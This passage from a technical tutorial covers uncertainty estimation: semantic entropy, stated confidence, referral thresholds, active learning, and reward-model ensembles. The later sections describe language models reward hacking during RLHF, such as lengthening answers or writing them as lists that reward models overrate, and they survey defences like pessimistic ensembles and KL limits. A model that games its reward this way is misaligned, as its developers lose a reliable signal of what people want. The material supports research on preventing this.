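3. Take each group's share of the $K$ answers as its probability, and compute the entropy of these shares.

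Suppose ten answers to the question about Australia are "Canberra" three times, "It's Canberra" twice, "The capital is Canberra" once, "Sydney" twice, "It's Sydney" once and "Melbourne" once. Grouping them by meaning gives shares of 0.6 for Canberra, 0.3 for Sydney and 0.1 for Melbourne.

| Ten sampled answers | Entropy over wordings (bits) | Semantic entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The answers above | 2.45 | 1.30 |
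| Canberra, in five wordings used twice each | 2.32 | 0 |
| Sydney, in five wordings used twice each | 2.32 | 0 |

Grouping removes the variation in wording, so the second row correctly shows no uncertainty about the answer. The third row gets the same score even though every answer is wrong.

High semantic entropy indicates missing knowledge only if the question has one right answer. The capital of Australia isn't random, so a spread over three cities can only come from the model's lack of knowledge. For a request such as "Name an Australian city", the same spread would be appropriate. The usual split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty would count both cases as aleatoric, because semantic entropy uses only one setting of the weights.

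*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the method detects only confabulations, false answers that change arbitrarily from sample to sample. According to *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), the method's inventors treated confidently wrong answers as a separate phenomenon. The same paper found that such answers account for only some false outputs. In nine models with 0.8 billion to 72 billion weights, the model had given the correct answer a probability of at least 20% in 16% to 47% of the cases where its output was false.

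Agreement between samples works much better in some studies than in others. Semantic entropy scored only 0.55 on TriviaQA in the gradient study, while Zhang and colleagues, who drew each answer from a different sample of the adapter, got 0.82 on the same benchmark with simple agreement. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on factual, mathematics and programming questions, using Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3. Two methods that measure agreement among sampled answers did best overall, although the results depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering.

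### Stated and trained confidence

Asking a model to state its confidence takes almost no extra computation. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had two models answer 100 TriviaQA questions and give a confidence with each answer. After the researchers corrected errors in the benchmark, this confidence separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples. All three samples agreed with the original answer in six of the 17 cases where it was wrong. The AUROCs are imprecise because there were so few wrong answers. Rewording the request also changed the stated confidence by 4 to 8 points on average, enough to change 4% to 9% of decisions at a threshold of 80%.

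Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, got a very different result when they asked ten open models to state their confidence before answering multiple-choice questions. The correlation between stated confidence and accuracy, measured as the probability a model gave to the correct option, was only 0.04. They then trained an adapter and a small output layer to predict this accuracy, and the correlation rose to 0.73 on new topics. Some of the increase may come from reading confidence off the output layer instead of from text.

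They also measured each model's consistency, which is 1 if it gives one option all the probability and 0 if it spreads the probability evenly. For example, a model that gives a wrong option 97% and the three others 1% each has an accuracy of 0.01 and a consistency of 0.88. The table shows how closely the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, followed each quantity.

| Test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
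|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, close to the training questions | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine, on topics absent from training | 0.81 | 0.94 |

Across models, trained confidence followed accuracy on questions similar to the training questions, but on less similar ones it followed how consistently the model gave the same answer. For example, confidence trained on arithmetic followed consistency when the models were tested on science or medicine. On the medical questions, the Qwen model's trained confidence was often high when the model reliably chose the same wrong option, and that confidence never fell below the 25% expected from guessing.

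Consistency tracking appeared early in training and carried over to every subject, while accuracy tracking came later and was limited to particular subjects. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can learn from examples which familiar topics it does badly on, but on a new topic it can rely only on its own answer probabilities. A false belief can produce the same internal signal as a true one, so some errors may be undetectable from inside the model.

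This matters for methods that read confidence from a model's internal activations. In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on how those activations change from layer to layer. In 41 of 45 combinations of model and task, the classifier was a better guide to which answers to withhold than the top softmax probability. For Llama-3.3-70B on a broad set of exam questions, the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all possible thresholds, fell from 23.6% to 14.9%. But each classifier was trained and tested on questions from the same data set, and Yax and colleagues would expect a classifier in that situation to learn where a model tends to fail. Before using such a classifier on new subjects, an analyst needs to test it on labelled questions from those subjects.

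## Act on the uncertainty

People use uncertainty estimates to decide which predictions to accept, which data to collect, and how much to trust a learned score that another program maximises.

### Abstain or ask for help

Suppose a clinic's classifier reads cell images. An undetected mistake costs $500 on average, a specialist's review costs $20, and the specialist misreads 1% of images. If the classifier is wrong with probability $e$ and the specialist with probability $h$, referral is cheaper when

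$$500\,e>20+500\,h,\qquad\text{or}\qquad e>h+\frac{20}{500}=0.05$$

The clinic should therefore accept predictions with at least 95% confidence and refer the rest.

This threshold works only if the confidence is calibrated. If predictions made with 97% confidence are right only 90% of the time, accepting one costs $50 on average instead of $15, while referring it costs $25. If the specialist has time for only fifty images a day, the clinic can send the fifty least confident ones, and then only the ranking of the images by confidence matters.

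When abstaining has a fixed cost, total uncertainty is usually a better guide than disagreement, because the probability $e$ includes both kinds of uncertainty. If every member of an ensemble gives an image a 50% chance of being abnormal, a rule based on disagreement would accept the prediction because the members agree, even though either answer would cost $250 on average.

Epistemic uncertainty becomes useful when the specialist's error rate varies between inputs. If the image is ambiguous to everyone, the specialist also has a 50% chance of being wrong, and the review wastes $20. But the specialist may know the answer if that type of cell was missing from the classifier's training data.

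In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) studied referral for robots. Their policy, SmolVLA, is a network that turns camera images, a written instruction and the robot's state into movements. They tested it on ten simulated household tasks and handed the most uncertain starting situations to a "supervisor", a policy trained on more demonstrations.

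Their uncertainty score is the variance of a Gaussian process on the features of one trained policy. With $z$ for the features of a new situation, $Z$ for those of the training demonstrations, $k$ for a Gaussian kernel and $K$ for its values between demonstrations,

$$u(z)=1-k(z,Z)\,(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\,k(Z,z)$$

With a single demonstration and a tiny $\lambda$, a situation whose similarity to the demonstration is 0.9 scores 0.19, and one whose similarity is 0.5 scores 0.75. Computing the score doesn't require a second policy. The faster version took 0.8 minutes of GPU time to score 500 situations, while measuring the disagreement between two policies took 38.8 minutes.

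The table shows how much referral improved success, where 0 is random referral and 1 is the best possible choice in hindsight. The last column comes from separately trained policies and includes altered inputs, such as a reworded instruction or a blacked-out camera.

| Score used for referral | Across all tasks | Within a task, standard starts | Within a task, altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement of two policies | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
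| Variance on camera and language features | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Variance on action features | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Number of demonstrations of the task | 0.52 | – | – |

Across tasks, a count of demonstrations did as well as any uncertainty score, so the comparison across tasks mostly measures whether a score identifies tasks the policy has rarely seen. Within a task, no score did well from the standard starting positions. After ten rounds of extra training, about 44% of the variance in success came from differences between repeated runs of the same situation, which no score computed beforehand could predict.

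The uncertainty scores were more useful when inputs were altered, partly because the supervisor had trained on the same kinds of alteration. With the wrist camera blacked out, the supervisor succeeded in 50% of runs and the original policy in none. But when the target object was partly hidden, the supervisor did 9 percentage points worse than the original policy, so referring those cases lowered the success rate. Mild image noise raised some uncertainty scores without making the robot fail more often. An unfamiliar situation is therefore worth referring only if the robot is likely to fail and the supervisor is likely to do better. These tests were all run in simulation, and the supervisor was another policy standing in for a human.

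### Choose what data to collect

In active learning, the analyst trains a model on a few labelled examples, scores a pool of unlabelled ones, has people label those with the highest scores, and retrains. The score should predict how much the model would learn from an example's label.

Suppose an ensemble has two equally plausible members. Both give the positive class a probability of 50% on input A, but on input B one member gives it 90% and the other 30%. The entropy of the averaged prediction is 1 bit for A and 0.97 bits for B, so if we choose the input with the highest entropy to label, we choose A. But that label can't help us tell which member is right, because both gave it the same probability.

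On the second input, a positive label raises the first member's probability of being right from 50% to 75%, and a negative label lowers it to 12.5%. On average, the label provides 0.30 bits about which member is right. This equals the disagreement between their predictions, because mutual information is symmetric. Selection by mutual information therefore picks the second input. Selection by entropy could keep requesting labels for noisy inputs indefinitely, because their entropy stays high however many labels people provide.

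Keller and colleagues also used their scores to request new demonstrations. If the noise is the same everywhere, ranking by the variance of a Gaussian process gives the same order as ranking by mutual information. They drew tasks at random, favouring uncertain ones, and requested a demonstration from the most uncertain starting situation in each. They made 75 requests, five per round.

| Selection | Success after 75 requests | New demonstrations obtained |
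|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.7% | 46 |
| Disagreement of two policies | 61.9% | 69 |
| A different two-policy score | 64.4% | 63 |
| Variance on camera and language features | 65.7% | 75 |
| Variance on action features | 61.8% | 75 |

Every uncertainty score beat random selection, but some of the gain may come from avoiding repeats. The procedure could request demonstrations that the policy already had, and only 46 of random selection's 75 requests were new. The Gaussian process avoids repeats automatically, because its variance drops around each demonstration as soon as the analyst adds it. Seven of the ten tasks also started with no demonstrations, which made the gaps easy to find. The averages come from three training runs, too few to rank the uncertainty scores.

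The evidence is weaker for reward models, which predict how much people will like a language model's answer. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which selection by ensemble did no better than random selection, and the estimated epistemic uncertainty was only weakly related to error. Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model, according to *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023).

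Choosing which inputs to label by ensemble disagreement also misses mistakes that all the members share. Labelling some randomly chosen inputs as well can reveal these mistakes. The random examples can also be used for calibration and conformal prediction, for which the selected examples are unsuitable because they no longer resemble the inputs the model will receive.

### Restrain an optimiser

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model $r$ on their choices. Developers usually assume that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability $\sigma(r_A-r_B)$. They then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. A simpler method, best-of-$n$, leaves the language model unchanged, generates $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest reward.

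Both methods search for high scores, so they tend to find answers that the reward model overrates, a problem called reward hacking or overoptimisation. If the scores have Gaussian errors with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, then by Afrin and Shihab's bound the highest-scoring of $n$ answers is overrated by at most $s\sqrt{2\ln n}$ on average, or about $2.6s$ for 32 answers.

A common defence is to train several reward models and penalise disagreement between them. Suppose three reward models score three answers.

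| Answer | Scores | Mean | Mean minus one standard deviation | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| B | 5.0, 1.0, 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| C | 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Ranking by the mean puts B above A because one model scores B very highly, while the other two rules put A above B. Suppose that C is a long, repetitive answer worth only 1.0, and that all three models score long answers too highly. Their scores for C are close together, so the penalty is tiny and C ranks first under all three rules.

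If the three scores fairly represented what B might be worth, B would be better than A on average, so Bayesian averaging alone would favour B, without a penalty. A penalty makes sense if bad answers do more harm than good ones do good, or if the ensemble misrepresents the uncertainty and the optimiser exploits its errors.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of five small reward models. They replaced the human judges with a larger reward model and, in some experiments, reversed a quarter of its labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-$n$ and up to 12,500 answers per question, ensembles improved the final result by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, using the ensemble's mean score still led to overoptimisation, but using the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple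 of the variance, did not.

In reinforcement learning, those two conservative rules reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small penalty on the KL divergence between the trained language model and the original one. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained a model five times from different random seeds and fine-tuned each version five times as a reward model. They then used these reward models to select the best of $n$ summaries, and a larger reward model compared each selected summary with one from the original language model. The selected summary scored higher in 85.3% of cases when a single reward model chose it, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble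 from five runs. The rule for combining the ensemble's scores made little difference, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it.

Their experiments also produced real versions of answer C. When they trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% among both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Training for quality doubled the length of summaries, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter and led them to leave out numbers. All the reward models in each ensemble gave higher scores to answers with these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves answers far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

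Afrin and Shihab prove that an error shared by all the models can't be detected from their scores alone. Answer C gets the same three scores whether its true value is 1.0 and all the models overrate it by 3, or its true value is 4.0 and they are right. Telling these cases apart takes outside evidence, such as a human judgement or an exact check of the answer. In their test, five reward models scored 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and 44 of the problems had at least one correct answer. Ranking the answers by mean score picked a correct one for 12 problems. Ranking them by lowest score did so for 13, as did penalizing disagreement between the models.

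Ensemble members can also disagree just because their scores are offset from one another. Adding 5 to all of one model's scores for a question doesn't change how it ranks the answers, but it increases the spread across the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a training term that keeps the scores centred near zero. *RewardUQ* (2026) warns that practitioners often overlook this step.

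Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual rules are versions of one formula:

$$\tilde r=-\beta\,\ln\Big(\frac1M\sum_m e^{-r_m/\beta}\Big)$$

A very large $\beta$ gives the mean, and a $\beta$ near zero gives the lowest score. For answer B, the result is 2.35 at $\beta=10$, which still beats A, and 1.61 at $\beta=1$, which doesn't. If the scores are Gaussian, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. For other scores, this approximation is close when $\beta$ is large but can be too low when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta=1$ it gives B 0.13, which is below all three of its scores.

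Pessimism can also fail to separate a good answer from a bad one. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) constructs a case in which a pessimistic rule scores each answer by the lowest reward it gets under any reward function still consistent with the data. Two candidate answers both score zero, so the rule can't pick out the good one.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiplied the KL penalty by the variance of the reward instead of changing the reward itself. The language model could then move less freely towards answers with uncertain scores. Using GPT-2 and an ensemble of ten reward models, they trained 80 language models with this penalty and 80 with an ordinary one. The share that ended up worse than the original model was 5% with the new penalty and 29% with the ordinary one, while the average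 reward did not differ significantly.

The same paper reports risk 5 to 29 percentage points lower in six other tests. In these tests, a large language model gave each answer a range of scores, training used random values from that range, and the midpoint counted as the true reward. This setup has random noise but no shared error, so it can't test the problem with answer C. The new penalty was also stronger than the ordinary one whenever the range was wider than about 3.5 points on a 100-point scale, so some of the benefit may come from staying closer to the original model.

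The more recent *RewardUQ* compared uncertainty estimates from ensembles, dropout and a Laplace approximation on the last layer, and none was consistently best. The model's size and starting point mattered most. Methods that keep the network fixed and train only a small output layer did much better when the network had already been trained as a reward model. The comparison didn't include reinforcement learning.

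Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model to predict a range of scores and adjusted the range with conformal prediction. On the half of the test answers with the lowest uncertainty under each method, their model explained 54% of the variance in human helpfulness ratings, compared with 40% for a deep ensemble. They proposed giving answers with wide ranges less weight in reinforcement learning, but left a full test to future work. Reinforcement learning also shifts the language model's answers away from the calibration examples, so the conformal guarantee no longer holds.

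*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) found that reducing rewards in proportion to their uncertainty cut reward hacking by 93.6% in grid worlds, small simulated environments much simpler than language.

Developers can also limit the optimisation itself. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a language model should move from its starting point when the reward model has learned from $M$ comparisons. If $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $s$ the standard deviation of true rewards and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question, the achievable gain is at most about

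$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(pM)\}}$$

The allowance should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With ten times as many comparisons, it should rise by about 2.3 units of KL divergence, which in best-of-$n$ means roughly ten times as many answers. With $p=1$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit on the gain by only 41%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-weight reward model, the predicted dependence on $M$ fitted the results with an $R^2$ of 97% to 99%.

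A limit on KL divergence restricts how far the language model can exploit an error even when all the reward models share it, because the limit doesn't depend on the reward models disagreeing. But as Eisenstein and colleagues point out, it doesn't correct the error, and it also restricts changes that would reliably improve the answers.
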